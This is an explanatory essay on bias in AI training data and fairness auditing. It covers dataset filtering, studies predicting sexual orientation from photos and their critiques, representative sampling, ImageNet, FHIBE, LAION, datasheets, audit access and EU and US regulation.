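PMI = log [P(word and removed) / (P(word) × P(removed))]

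The measure is zero if pages containing a word are removed as often as other pages, and positive if they are removed more often. Words for sexual orientation had the highest values, well above those for race or ethnicity. These words included "heterosexual", so part of the explanation must be that pages about any orientation tend to mention sex.

Dodge and colleagues also read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22 per cent of those with "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those with "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual, including pages about same-sex marriage. Most of the pages they read were the kind the filter was meant to remove. With such a small sample, the percentages could easily be off by more than 10 points, but they suggest that the filter also removed many harmless pages.

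The filter also removed pages in some dialects far more often than pages in others. Dodge and colleagues used a program trained on 60 million tweets to estimate the dialect of each page.

| Most likely dialect of the page | Share removed by the word list | Share of the final collection |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
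| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These figures imply that African American English made up only about 0.11 per cent of the pages before the word list was applied. Dropping the list would have kept many more pages in the dialect, but they would still have been very rare. The estimates are uncertain, because a program trained on tweets may misjudge longer or more formal writing. They also don't measure how many pages Black authors wrote, since many of them publish in standard English.

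Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to filter training data, and expect models trained on the filtered text to work less well on text by and about minorities. They did not test this by training models with and without the filter. But researchers who tried to make already trained language models less toxic found that the models became disproportionately worse at predicting African American English and text that mentioned minority identities, and that stronger detoxification widened the gap.

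Some developers soon took account of the finding. *BLOOM* (2022), on a multilingual language model, cites it as a warning that filters can add their own bias to that of the web. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a collection that identifies adult content by checking web addresses against a list of about 3.7 million entries. The list was made for uses such as controlling internet access in schools, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week.

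This method is less likely to filter out a news article about same-sex marriage, because a single word is no longer enough to exclude it. But an error in the list can affect an entire website. The list also covers some social networks and other sites where users post adult material, so harmless posts there could be excluded too.

### Predicting orientation from dating photographs

In the third case, the data made people's orientation easier to detect. In a 2018 study, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski predicted sexual orientation from photographs on an American dating site. They used 35,326 pictures of white users, about half of whom were looking for a same-sex partner. A network trained to recognise individuals turned each face into about 4,000 numbers, and a second model learned which numbers were associated with being gay.

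With one picture per person, the model scored 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five pictures, it scored 0.91 and 0.83. People who looked at single pictures scored 0.61 and 0.54. The figures are often quoted as percentages of correct answers, but they measure something else, the area under the curve or AUC:

AUC = P(score of a random gay person > score of a random straight person)

Given photographs of one gay man and one straight man, the model gives the gay man the higher score 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This figure doesn't measure how accurately the model would identify gay men in the general population, where people don't come in such pairs and most are straight.

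Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, show how much this matters. If p is the share of people who are gay, α the share of gay people the model classifies correctly and β the share of straight people it classifies correctly, then:

precision = pα / [pα + (1 − p)(1 − β)]

With a base rate of 4 per cent and 90 per cent accuracy in both groups, precision is only 27 per cent.

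Wang and Kosinski's model was less accurate than that. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.81 allows a threshold that classifies about 73 per cent of each group correctly. Among 10,000 men, 400 of them gay, the model would flag about 293 gay men and 2,567 straight men, so about 10 per cent of the men it flagged would be gay.

A higher threshold would improve precision but miss more gay men. Kosinski and Wang illustrate this in *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in March 2022. Their example uses 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and the accuracy they reached with five pictures per person.

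| Men selected | Gay | Straight | Precision | Share of all gay men found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 7 | 93 | 7% | 10% |
| 100 with the highest scores | 47 | 53 | 47% | 67% |
| 30 with the highest scores | 23 | 7 | 77% | 33% |
| 10 with the highest scores | 9 | 1 | 90% | 13% |

Gelman and colleagues write that neither this study nor an earlier one with human judges suggests that more than half of the people flagged in the general population would be gay. They are right about a search meant to find most gay men, but not about one limited to the very highest scores.

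### Faces, grooming and websites

Wang and Kosinski found that the faces the model rated most likely to belong to gay people were less typical of their gender. Gay men, for example, tended to have narrower jaws and longer noses. Wang and Kosinski connected this with the theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, offer a simpler explanation. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about themselves, including their appearance and habits. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians, gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people, and young straight men were more likely to have beards than young gay men. Given a straight woman and a lesbian, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and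 tossing a coin if both or neither do, is right 63 per cent of the time. Adding six more questions, about things such as hair length and lipstick, raises this to 70 per cent, almost equal to the model's 71 per cent for women.

Camera angle could explain some of the apparent differences in facial shape. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that straight men more often photograph themselves this way. They also cite an early study using social media, in which people identified gay men with about 58 per cent accuracy, but only 52 per cent from Facebook pictures posted by the men's friends. Their questionnaire is strong evidence that presentation could account for the result for women, but they report no comparable figure for men, for whom the model was more accurate.

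Kosinski and Wang answered that the outline of the face alone gave over 70 per cent accuracy for men and over 60 per cent for women. They added that a network trained to recognise the same person in different pictures should mostly ignore make-up and style. Later tests weaken this defence.

In *A Replication Study*, a master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2019) used 20,910 new photographs of people in many countries. With one picture per person, the AUC was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women. The outline of the face was among the weakest clues in this data, and the eyes were the strongest for women. Leuner then reduced each picture to 25 coloured squares, which removed the shape of the face. The AUC was still 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women.

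Leuner's results do not fully support the critics either. He found only weak links between orientation and the angle of the head, though he tested each direction separately. Balancing the number of men with beards or glasses hardly reduced the model's accuracy. Three people also changed their appearance to fit a gay stereotype in one portrait and a straight stereotype in another. The model gave the same answer for both portraits of each person, but six pictures are too few to prove much.

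Another possible explanation is that a model learned to recognise the dating site. All the pictures of straight people came from one site, while about 90 per cent of the pictures Leuner downloaded of gay men, and 93 per cent of those of lesbians, came from two sites for gay users only. The sites may have compressed pictures differently or attracted people from different countries. Leuner would have needed to compare gay and straight users of the same site to rule out this explanation.

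Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, found that a model could predict orientation better than chance from just a thin border of background around a face, or from just three numbers, one for the brightness of each colour. Kosinski and Wang list this study and Leuner's as successful replications. Both support the claim that dating photographs reveal orientation, but they also show that a model doesn't need the shape of the face to detect it.

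The original figures may not be reliable. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Gelman published a reanalysis by a collaborator of an anonymous psychologist, who shuffled the study's shared data, repeated the selection of pictures and got AUCs below 0.57. Gelman had not checked the reanalysis. Wang and Kosinski had added a little noise to the shared data to protect people's identities, but expected it to change the results only minimally.

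### The danger of a wrong or right guess

Kosinski and Wang describe their study as a warning, because companies and governments already had the same tools. They argue that the threat to privacy is the same whether the clues come from biology or grooming, since people make many choices about their appearance unconsciously. Dawei Wang's results support them. He found that blurring or covering a face did not reliably hide orientation, so he wants companies and governments to bear the burden of protecting people.

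Leuner wrote in 2018 that at least eight countries had the death penalty for homosexuality or homosexual acts. Police in such countries could use even an inaccurate model to choose whom to watch or question. At a precision of 10 per cent, nine out of ten people they selected would be straight, and they would be in danger too.

Nobody knows how well the models would work if officials used them on the people most at risk. Both studies used photographs of people who had stated their orientation on a dating site and may have wanted their pictures to show it. People who have to hide their orientation may dress and pose differently. The datasets also left out bisexual people, and Leuner's reviewers rejected pictures that did not seem to match the user's stated gender, which may have removed some transgender people.

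### Testing for a trait that nobody records

Tomasev, Kay and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, point out that most fairness tests assume that researchers know which group each person belongs to. They call sexual orientation and gender identity typical "unobserved characteristics" because they are often missing from the data, unknown or impossible to measure. Without this information, a welfare agency cannot calculate separate false positive rates for gay and straight claimants.

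The agency could ask claimants to disclose their sexual orientation voluntarily, but the answers could mislead it. In an invented example, 1,000 gay and 9,000 straight people have made correct claims, and a model wrongly flags 20 per cent of the gay claimants and 10 per cent of the straight ones. Only 300 of the gay claimants disclose their orientation, and the agency counts everyone else as straight. If those 300 are better off than the other gay claimants, the model might wrongly flag only 36 of them. The agency would then measure false positive rates of 12 per cent for gay claimants and about 11 per cent for straight claimants, a gap of about one percentage point when the true gap is ten.

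Guessing people's orientation from photographs would not solve the problem. If a classifier labelled 73 per cent of each group correctly and its mistakes were unrelated to the welfare model's, the measured rates would be about 12 and 10 per cent. The agency would also have a list of suspected gay people, which someone could leak or misuse. Accurate records carry the same risk, and the law often restricts collecting them.

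Developers can test some systems without knowing anything about their users. Dixon and colleagues needed only sentences with different identity words, and researchers can compare search results for different identities in the same way. But these tests work only when the identity appears in the input, so they would not reveal whether a welfare model flags gay couples more often because of their addresses or past relationships.

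Tomasev and colleagues therefore call for new approaches to fairness that do not depend on observed traits, and for research in which the affected communities take part. Gay and transgender claimants could tell an agency which questions or inputs were likely to cause problems without the agency recording their sexual orientation or gender identity. Their accounts could identify a problem but not show how often it occurred.

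## Building a representative dataset

Measuring how often a problem occurs requires a dataset that covers the people it affects. Developers whose systems fail a group often promise "representative" data, but the word has several meanings. Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace these meanings in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*.

### Four designs for one city

When the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed representative sampling in 1895, some colleagues doubted that a sample could stand for a whole population. Kiaer wanted the sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the population, which is still the most familiar meaning of "representative". Machine-learning researchers also call a dataset representative when it has equal numbers from each group, when it has enough cases from every group, or when it resembles the population in which a system will be used.

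In a hypothetical city of a million adults, 90 per cent belong to group A, 9 per cent to group B and 1 per cent to group C. Developers want to test a model that screens benefit claims, and they can afford 3,000 records. Benefit claimants are 60 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 10 per cent C.

| Design | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the population | 2,700 | 270 | 30 |
| Equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
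| At least 400 from each group | 2,200 | 400 | 400 |
| Match the claimants | 1,800 | 900 | 300 |

Suppose the model is wrong about 5 per cent of people in A, 10 per cent in B and 20 per cent in C. Its overall error rate would be 5.6 per cent in the first sample, 11.7 in the second, 7.7 in the third and 8.0 in the fourth, and only the fourth matches the rate to expect across the city.

The developers can still calculate the other averages from an unequal sample if they know each person's chance of entering it. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. In the design with equal numbers, each sampled member of A stands for 900 adults, each member of B for 90 and each member of C for 10. Weighting the results accordingly gives 5.6 per cent again. Developers cannot weight photographs collected from the web this way, because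 nobody knows how likely any person was to appear in them.

Researchers also have to decide whom a sample should represent. For *Middletown*, a bestselling study from 1929, Robert and Helen Lynd chose the city of Muncie, Indiana, to be "as representative as possible" of American life. They left the city's growing Black population out of their results. One table gives the share of schoolchildren who agreed that the white race was the best on earth, but excludes Black pupils' answers. Many readers took the book as a portrait of the whole country.

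### How many people are enough

If a model is wrong about a share p of a random sample of n people, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The table shows the result for an error rate of 10 per cent.

| People in each group | Margin for one group's error rate | Margin for the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points | 8.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |
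| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many people. With the 30 members of group C in the first design, the margin would be about 11 points, more than the error rate itself.

Some measures use only part of a group. If 3 per cent of 1,000 claimants committed fraud, the share of fraud that a model misses is calculated from only 30 cases.

Groups shrink quickly when researchers combine traits. Suppose a tenth of 10,000 people belong to a minority (1,000), half of those are women (500), a fifth of the women are over 65 (100), and a tenth of the older women are disabled (10). Dividing the 10,000 evenly by two genders, five age bands and six origins would give 60 groups of about 167 people, each with a margin of error of 4.6 percentage points. Even if the model treated all 60 groups alike, about three would fall outside that margin by chance.

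### ImageNet and Tiny Images

ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures, has been one of the most influential datasets in computer vision. Its creators entered nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, into image search engines and paid online workers to confirm that the pictures matched. Of its 21,841 categories, 2,832 described people.

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed these categories in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 of them as offensive or sensitive, including slurs and religions. Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each of the other 1,239, and only 158 scored high enough to keep. For example, a photograph cannot show that someone is a philanthropist. Search engines still return pictures for such words, usually the most distinctive ones. A search for Bahamians may bring up people in traditional costume,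 so a model trained on the results would learn a stereotype.

The remaining pictures were also unbalanced. In the 139 categories the team examined, an average of 6.2 per cent of pictures showed someone with dark skin, but the figure for "rapper" was 66.4 per cent. The team designed a tool that deletes pictures of the larger group until the proportions match a target chosen by the user, such as equal numbers or the proportions in a census.

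Balancing by deletion discards a lot of data. To protect privacy, the tool also drops a tenth of the smaller group, so a category with 900 pictures of men and 100 of women would shrink to 90 of each. Balancing skin colour at the same time would leave too few pictures, so the tool handles one trait at a time. The team did not publish its labels for individual pictures, because a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could distress them. Outsiders therefore can't use the labels to calculate a model's error rates for each group.

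ImageNet's website removed the rejected categories in 2021, but many developers kept using older copies. Luccioni and Crawford (2024) report in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* that only one of the 65 models they examined had used the cleaned version, although developers had trained 20 of them since its release. The cleaned version still contained 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories under other labels. The clean-up also had limited practical effect because it did not change the subset of 1,000 categories that most researchers use, only three of which describe people.

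Tiny Images, a collection of 79.3 million thumbnails from 2006, had similar faults. Its creators also took their labels from WordNet, and nearly 2,000 pictures carried the N-word, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. After Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane exposed these labels in *Large image datasets* (2020), the creators withdrew the whole collection and asked researchers to delete their copies. They explained that the collection was too large, and the pictures too small, for people to check reliably by eye (The Next Web, 2020).

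Withdrawing a dataset prevents new downloads from the official source but doesn't remove existing copies or datasets made from them. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) notes that Tiny Images was the source of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two smaller collections. Prabhu and Birhane had recommended deleting the offensive categories and argued that keeping datasets open allows outsiders to audit them.

### Photographs with and without consent

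In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, about a million photographs with measurements of facial features, to help developers make face recognition fairer. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, under licences that allowed reuse. That March NBC News reported that people in the pictures had not agreed to this use, and that photographers had not known about it. A photographer's licence doesn't establish that the person in the picture agreed to have their face measured.

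Prabhu and Birhane suggested replacing pictures taken without consent with paid ones, but asked whether only rich organisations could then afford a dataset. Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), presented in *Nature* in November 2025, gives an idea of the price. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people, who came from more than 80 countries and areas according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025). Everyone received at least their local minimum wage.

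Collecting FHIBE's pictures cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total comes to about $74 a picture, not counting the work of 25 Sony researchers, engineers and managers. At $30 a picture for collection alone, a set of 400 million would cost $12 billion.

Participants can withdraw their consent at any time. Sony then publishes a new version of the dataset without their pictures and tells users to delete the old one, but it can't undo research or software that already relied on those pictures.

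Sony's protections for participants also limited whom it could include. It accepted no children and nobody from mainland China, California, Illinois, Texas or Washington, probably because of privacy laws. Participants also had to pass an English test. Alice Xiang, who led the project, said in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that pictures of children would have made the dataset more diverse and useful, but would also have raised difficult questions about privacy and rights.

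Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. It ended up with too many younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older people. Even an equal division would have put only about 40 people in each group, so a measured error rate of 10 per cent would have a margin of error of 9 percentage points. Adding pictures of the same people helps less than adding more people, because a model may fail on the same face every time.

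Xiang's article *FHIBE* reports that models tested on the benchmark tended to work better for younger people and those with lighter skin, though this varied by model and task. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, misjudged people's gender because of their hairstyles. BLIP-2, which can answer questions about pictures, disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with rural settings and crime.

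Sony lets developers use FHIBE to test models and reduce bias, but not for general training. Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* points out that FHIBE therefore doesn't replace the scraped pictures developers train on. Sony also forbids using it to evaluate law enforcement tools, so British police could not have used it to test their face search.

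### Larger collections from the web

In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its presidential election poll but predicted the wrong winner. George Gallup, who was promoting his own much smaller polls, said the magazine had cared too much about sample size and too little about representativeness. A larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't correct selection bias.

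Developers of image models have made a similar bet on size. LAION's datasets consist of pictures from the web with the text that accompanied them, and developers have used them to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested whether hateful text became more common as the collection grew from 400 million pairs to an English-language set of more than two billion. They ran 3.2 million captions from the smaller set and 12.8 million from the larger through a program that detects hate speech, then calculated:

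hate content rate = 100 × captions scoring above a threshold / captions checked

Hateful text made up at most about 0.6 per cent of the smaller set and 0.7 per cent of the larger one. Birhane and colleagues put the relative increase at nearly 12 per cent. The rates are low, but 0.7 per cent of the larger set's 2.3 billion captions is about 16 million. The program used to detect hateful text can make mistakes, but it probably makes similar ones in both sets, so the comparison is more reliable than the rates.

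Size may not have caused the increase. LAION had relaxed the filter that checks whether a picture matches its text, lowering the required score from 0.30 to 0.28, and may also have drawn on lower-quality parts of the web. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to compare small and large sets built with the same sources and filters.

Results for models trained on the two sets are mixed. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises tests by Birhane and colleagues in which training on the larger set rather than the smaller one doubled one measure of gender skew and substantially increased racial skew. But for some smaller models, the larger set made harmful classifications of people less likely.

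### Datasheets

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that datasets come with a datasheet, like those that give the test results and recommended uses of electronic components. The dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what others should use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the datasheet questions about people, such as whether the dataset identifies groups by race or gender and whether the information came from the people themselves.

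A datasheet for an invented set of police records might contain these entries:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the police create the records? | To investigate incidents and plan patrols, not to measure crime |
| What do they contain? | 84,000 incidents from 2020 to 2024: 61,000 reported by the public and 23,000 discovered by officers |
| What is missing? | Unreported crime. In a survey, victims reported 60% of burglaries in the north and 30% in the south |
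| Who assigned the labels? | The first officer at the scene chose the offence. Supervisors changed 4% of the choices |
| How do they record ethnicity? | As the officer's impression, with no entry in 18% of cases |
| What did the cleaning remove? | 2,300 incidents without an exact address, half of them from one district |
| What are they unsuitable for? | Comparing drug use between districts |

If the police recorded 600 burglaries in the north and 450 in the south, a map based on the records would show more burglaries in the north. A developer who read the third entry could divide these counts by the reporting rates and estimate 1,000 burglaries in the north and 1,500 in the south. A datasheet would also have helped Amsterdam, where officials could not reconstruct which cases they had used to train Smart Check.

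Even a carefully completed datasheet can leave gaps. FHIBE's datasheet has a question about whether the sample is representative and how the creators checked. The answer covers only which pictures Sony left out, though a later answer describes the imbalances in age and ancestry. According to another answer, no information is missing, but participants could decline to give their pronouns.

Many developers of large models disclose far less. Birhane and colleagues say that the papers on Google's ALIGN, Imagen and Parti models conceal critical details about the training data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations add a training dataset to their registers only if it has a datasheet. That would make documentation a condition of using the data, but someone would still have to check the answers in the datasheet.

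### What better sampling can and cannot correct

Adding examples of a missing group can reduce a gap in accuracy, as it may have done for some of the companies in *Gender Shades*.

When the labels are wrong, more data can make a false result more convincing. Suppose 20 per cent of people in each of two groups break a rule, but investigators record violations for 16 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other. In a random sample of 100 people from each group, the false 6-point gap is within the margin of error of about 9 points. With 10,000 from each, the margin falls below 1 point, and the gap looks like a real difference in behaviour.

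A good sample does not correct a badly chosen target. Cnaf, for example, trained its model on random checks, but the model was still not designed to detect underpayments. A good sample can help researchers expose a badly chosen target if they also have a second, independent measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients' diagnoses.

Accurate data can also be a poor basis for a decision. In the 1880s American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two thirds of the benefit. They cited census figures that showed higher death rates among Black Americans, and claimed that the difference was permanent. Campaigners replied that death rates measured so soon after slavery could change, and that people had a right to equal treatment in any case. Neither argument depended on the census being wrong. From 1884 several northern states passed laws against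 the practice.

### Better coverage and surveillance

Some people would prefer not to be in a dataset. Chasalow and Levy cite a 2019 workshop called "Please Don't Include Us" and warn that the search for representative data can lead to surveillance, especially of people least able to refuse. If a government uses face recognition to track a minority, adding photographs of that minority to the training data will help it do so.

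The usual reply is that the cameras still scan people who are underrepresented in the data, and that the gaps expose them to more false matches. In an invented example, police scan 100,000 members of a minority, 50 of whom are on a watchlist. The old model finds 30 of the 50 and wrongly flags 100 other people. A new model, trained on more photographs of the minority, finds 45 and wrongly flags 10.

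The new model falsely matches 90 fewer people and finds 15 more of the people the police want. If the watchlist contains violent criminals, both changes are improvements. If it contains peaceful protesters, or gay people in a country that punishes homosexuality, the 15 extra matches could do more harm than the 90 false matches would have done.

The reply is therefore strongest where police would use the system anyway and the law limits whom they may look for. It is weaker where inaccuracy is the main reason police don't use the system. Essex Police, for example, paused its cameras after a study found racial bias, so correcting the bias could lead the force to use them again.

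Researchers can also collect more data about institutions rather than about the people those institutions watch. Chasalow and Levy point to projects that list missing datasets, such as statistics on police brutality, which powerful organisations have little reason to compile.

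## Auditing datasets and the systems trained on them

Audits are another way to collect data about institutions. An audit is a structured test of a dataset or system for errors or unequal treatment. How much an auditor can find depends largely on what the owner lets them see.

### What each kind of access allows

Auditors with no special access can send a system queries and compare the answers. Sweeney did this with names, and Buolamwini and Gebru did it with photographs. Such tests can prove that a system gives different results for different groups, but seldom why. Sweeney never established whether readers' clicks or the advertiser's choices had caused the pattern she found. The method also works only on systems that outsiders can query, and auditors can't lawfully test a welfare system by submitting invented claims. Sometimes the people affected don't know there is anything to test. *Private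 Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a lawyer who brought a complaint about Facebook job advertisements that employers had aimed only at men: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

An auditor can calculate a system's error rates from records of whom it selected and what investigators then found, if the records include a random sample. Journalists used such records to show that Sweden's model wrongly selected women more often than men, but they couldn't tell which inputs were responsible.

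Some owners keep the data and run the auditor's tests themselves, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports. The auditor chooses the tests but has to trust the owner's results, and can't easily follow up a surprising one. The IMA, the British citizens' rights monitor, depended even more on the owner, DWP. DWP showed IMA staff classified information during a visit, so the IMA could publish its conclusion but not the evidence. DWP also told the IMA about its entry in a public register, in which it had withheld nearly everything about its training data.

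An auditor who has access to the model itself can change one trait at a time and measure the effect on the score, as reporters did in Rotterdam. But this test can't show which scores were wrong, because the model doesn't contain the actual outcomes for the people it scores.

Auditors can examine training data to find out who is missing and what the labels mean. Rotterdam's data included only 52 people under 27, a fault that would have been very hard to find by testing the model alone. But the records rarely show how each person came to be included, and auditors also need the model to see what it learned from the data.

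More access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. Rotterdam withheld its labels, so reporters there couldn't calculate error rates, although reporters in Sweden did so without seeing any model. Commercial secrecy can block access altogether. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, American courts have often refused to let defendants see the source code of software that produced evidence against them.

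### When nobody recorded the group

An auditor comparing groups has to know who belongs to each. British equality law protects nine traits, including race, sex, disability and religion. DWP tested its model for Universal Credit advances on only one of them, age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. For most of the others it would have needed claimants' answers to an optional questionnaire. DWP uses these answers only if at least 70 per cent of the people concerned have answered, and too few of the claimants flagged by the model had.

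A threshold makes sense because people who answer may differ from those who don't. But DWP kept using the model without any published test for the other eight traits. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's warning to MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

Fraud makes the problem worse. DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so the age or nationality on a fraudulent request may be invented. Even if many fraudulent requests appear to come from young people, this doesn't prove young people commit more fraud. A higher response rate to the questionnaire would not solve this.

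An agency can survey randomly chosen claimants to fill some of the gaps, and keep their answers from the staff who decide on claims. If it can persuade even a few hundred people who skipped the questionnaire to answer, it will see how much they differ from the rest. The agency could also link its files to other official records that include people's ethnicity or disability. This avoids asking anyone again, but recent immigrants and people who avoid public services may be missing from those records too.

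Where neither is possible, researchers can estimate race from a person's surname and address. For a surname s, an area a and a group g, the usual formula is:

P(g | s, a) = P(g | s) × P(a | g) / Σ P(h | s) × P(a | h)

The sum covers every group h. Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, and that 0.20 per cent of the country's Black residents live in a certain area, compared with 0.05 per cent of its white residents. The probability that someone with that surname in that area is Black is then 0.4 × 0.20 / (0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05), or about 73 per cent. The formula assumes that, within each group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live in a given area.

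In a hypothetical example, 2,000 members of a minority and 8,000 other people have made correct claims. A model wrongly flags 20 per cent of the minority and 10 per cent of the others. Researchers infer each person's group and are right for 80 per cent of the minority and 95 per cent of the others, so they misclassify 400 people from each group. The table compares the actual false positive rates with those the researchers would measure.

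| | True rate | Measured, if the mistakes are unrelated to the flags | Measured, if both depend on address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 20% | 18% | 22% |
| Others | 10% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

In the middle column, the mistakes mix the two groups, so the measured gap is a quarter smaller than the true gap. The researchers could correct for this if they knew how often their guesses were wrong, for instance from a small survey.

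In the last column, the model flags people in mostly minority areas more often, and the researchers also use area to guess who belongs to the minority. They therefore miss minority members who live elsewhere, of whom the model flags only 10 per cent, and wrongly count other residents of those areas as minority members, of whom it flags 20 per cent. This makes the measured gap too large, and the same correction would make it larger still. Audits of welfare and policing models run a serious risk of this error because those models often use location or related information.

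Guesses about race can also be used to exclude people. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes how Facebook sorted users by "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers exclude some of these groups. Facebook later removed the categories for housing, credit and employment advertisements. An agency that infers race for an audit therefore has to keep the results away from the staff and systems that make its decisions.

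### European rules on training data

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the data behind high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, policing and welfare. Under Article 10, training and test data must suit the system's purpose and be "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and gaps as possible. The European Commission's *Article 10* page shortens this to "representative, and free of errors", a standard hardly any real dataset could meet. According to a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the requirements also cover labels.

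Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a feedback loop lets a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Developers must identify gaps in the data and take steps against any biases they find. The Act would have made it harder for Rotterdam's developers to go ahead with a training set they considered probably unrepresentative, though the phrase "sufficiently representative" leaves room for argument.

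Technical standards are supposed to make such words more precise. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers how developers manage quality within their organisations.

The delay was one reason the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The requirements for most high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

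Systems already in use before those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that introduced a high-risk welfare model in 2026 could therefore run it unchanged for about four years before Article 10 applied, and a private employer could keep an unchanged recruiting tool indefinitely. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply to both.

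The amendment also widens access to sensitive data. European data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The original Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such information in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems. A city that has bought a model can now check it for ethnic bias even if the supplier never did, though the extension does not require it to.

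Organisations may use sensitive data in this way only if other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must limit who can see the data and give no other party access. They must also record why they needed the data, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

These conditions protect people from misuse but make independent audits harder. An outside auditor would probably have to let the owner run the tests, as in Amsterdam, and a later auditor might find that the owner had deleted the data needed to repeat them. Public bodies that enforce equality law will have somewhat better access because they can obtain documents about a system through the authority that supervises it. However, the most useful documents may not exist until the high-risk requirements apply.

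### American rules on discriminatory results

American rules concentrate more on outcomes. New York City requires bias audits for some automated hiring tools, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) note in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. An independent auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the highest group's share. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.80. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The law sets no pass mark, and the audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability.

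Compliance appears to be poor. Researchers who searched the websites of several hundred employers after the law took effect found audits on only a few. The others may not have broken the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its tool plays a large enough part in decisions. Employers judge that for themselves, and outsiders can't tell which have no tool and which are ignoring the rule. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective.

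In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. Most of the harm from biased training data takes this form, because it can happen without anyone intending it. The order did not repeal the underlying laws, and private plaintiffs can still sue under some of them, but an employer that expects no federal investigation has less reason to pay for an audit.

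As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and required many users to assess their systems every year. In 2025, legislators postponed these duties to the end of June 2026 to give themselves time to revise the law.

### Public registers and the risk of helping fraudsters

The Netherlands and Britain have public registers in which authorities describe their algorithms. Outsiders could compare the Dutch register's account of Amsterdam's pilot with the journalists' findings. Britain's register, launched in 2021, stayed almost empty for years. According to Trendall, it had 125 entries by April 2026, all but nine of them from 2025 or later. Government guidance requires departments to publish entries, but no law does.

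DWP published its entry for the advances model in December 2025. According to the entry, the labels come from the outcomes of earlier requests for an advance, so the model learns at least partly from officials' past decisions. DWP withheld 17 other answers, including those on how it collected and cleaned the data, how many records it used, and how complete and representative they were.

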